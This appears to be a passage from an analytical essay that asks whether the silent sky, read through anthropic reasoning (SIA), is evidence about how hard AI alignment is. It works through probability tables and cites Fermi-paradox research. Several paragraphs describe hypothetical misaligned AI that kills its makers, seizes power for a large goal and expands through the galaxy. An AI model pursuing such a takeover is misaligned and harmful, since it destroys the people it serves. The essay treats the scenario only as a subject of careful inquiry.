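Without SIA, the absence of any sign of aliens may need no explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this absence seems strange only because people multiply single best guesses for quantities they know almost nothing about.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and would almost certainly have at least one. But if we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

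Based on their estimates of the uncertainties, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52% before taking the silence into account, and between 53% and 99.6% afterwards, depending on how much the silence rules out. The largest uncertainty by far is how often life begins, so the silence mostly lowers that estimate and barely changes estimates of how long civilisations last. They call the silence only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

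Life appeared fairly soon after the Earth became habitable, but Hanson explains why this is weak evidence that life begins easily. In his example, someone has an hour to pick five locks that would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They will almost certainly fail. But in the rare cases where they succeed, they will on average have spent about 0.24 hours on each of the last two locks, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. Similarly, observers exist only on planets that have completed every step needed to produce them, so a short wait in a planet's history doesn't show that a step was easy.

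A commenter in a later discussion of Grace's argument put rough numbers on the alternatives.

| Possibility | Before looking at the sky | After seeing nothing | After also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% | About 0% |

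The last column leaves out simulations. An AI that killed its makers and then filled the galaxy would belong in the first row, not the third, so the absence of alien AI rules this out as a common fate. Without SIA, though, we should mainly conclude that there were probably few nearby civilisations it could have happened to.

### Why nobody would see it coming

Expanding civilisations would also affect who exists to observe the sky. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread quickly, visibly change the space they take over, and prevent anyone like us from arising there. It estimates that they already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

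If alien civilisations expanded fast enough, we would see none of them, because they would arrive soon after their light. In Olson and Ord's model, if civilisations expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, a fraction v³ of those whose light could have reached us have already arrived. At half the speed of light this is 12.5%, so most would still be visible. At 90% of the speed of light it is 73%. Hanson and colleagues conclude that a civilisation close enough for us to notice would probably have reached the Earth already and taken our place.

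This selection effect is stronger than the one for AI built on Earth. People were already alive when companies began training language models, so they can treat their survival as evidence, as the hospital patient does. But if an alien AI had taken over the Earth a billion years ago, no human would ever have existed. As with the Earth's habitability, there was nobody whose survival was in doubt, so unless we accept SIA, we learn very little about alien AI from the fact that none has taken over the Earth.

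SIA gives a more definite answer. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* finds that civilisations should be about as common as they can be without making our empty surroundings too improbable. On average, other civilisations would have taken 95% of the space within our descendants' reach before our descendants arrived.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) suggests that astronomers could test the idea of fast expansion by searching distant galaxies. Either way, the danger to us now from alien AI is tiny. If the typical wait is 200 million years, the chance that one arrives in any given century is about one in two million.

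### Whether the sky would look different if alignment were hard

From a distance, a galaxy settled by people with obedient machines would look much like one settled by a machine that had killed its makers. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote on Twitter that the puzzle of why we see no aliens is separate from AI, because it arises whether living creatures or superintelligences expand through space.

Some people have drawn conclusions about alignment from the absence of alien AI anyway. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that we should expect to see the effects of AI catastrophes elsewhere, and we see none. But we also see no civilisations that built aligned AI and prospered. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* concludes, more pessimistically, that AI which doesn't dominate others probably can't lead to a lasting good future, because otherwise the sky would look different. But the sky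 would also look different if dominating AIs usually spread.

The absence of visible alien AI can be evidence about how hard alignment is only if aligned and misaligned systems differ in how often they expand. Suppose 90% of civilisations at our stage end up with misaligned AI if alignment is hard, and 5% if it is easy. The rest end up with aligned AI. For the column without SIA, suppose also that there is a 20% chance that ten civilisations arose early and near enough for us to see any expansion, and an 80% chance that none did. The SIA column divides by q, as Olson and Ord do. Both columns start from a 50% probability that alignment is hard.

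| Which systems expand | Hard hypothesis, without SIA | Hard hypothesis, with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 50% |
| All aligned systems and half of misaligned ones | 50% | 64% |
| Only aligned systems | 52% | 90% |
| Only misaligned systems | 47% | 5% |

The third row requires misaligned systems that destroy their makers and then don't expand. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* discusses a suggestion by the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio that AI might not want to expand, because evolution did not shape it. The post replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably want to expand. This seems right for a system that seizes power to pursue some large goal, since more resources would usually help. It is less convincing for a cruder system that helps cause a deadly plague and then stops working when nobody is left to run the power stations.

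*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes machines that would stay put for a similar reason. Dougan thinks that falling birth rates may end civilisations, and that their machines remain unconscious tools that stop once nobody is left to use them. These machines don't kill anyone, so if he is right, the silence is not evidence that alignment is hard.

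The fourth row assumes that aligned systems stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that AI could make civilisations more rational and dissuade them from expanding for prestige. It replies that a rational civilisation would still have reasons to send out probes, such as preserving life and knowledge, but might do so quietly. If aligned systems expand quietly and misaligned ones expand visibly, the result is the same as in the fourth row, because we see only the misaligned ones. If both expand quietly, Grace's premise that we would have noticed an earlier AI also fails.

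The large numbers in the SIA column depend on interstellar travel being possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is impossible for everyone. Finnveden estimates that there are about 17 million billion Earth-like planets from which a civilisation could have reached us by now. If nobody can travel, nearly all of those planets could have civilisations at our stage without disturbing us, so SIA gives this possibility more than a trillion times the weight of the other possibilities. The number of civilisations at our stage is then the same whether alignment is hard or easy, so the probability that it is hard goes back to 50%.

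The likelihood ratio for the empty sky therefore seems very close to 1, even for someone who accepts SIA. If we discovered an expanding machine civilisation, we would know that AI can spread through space, but we would learn nothing about alignment until we found out whether its makers were alive.
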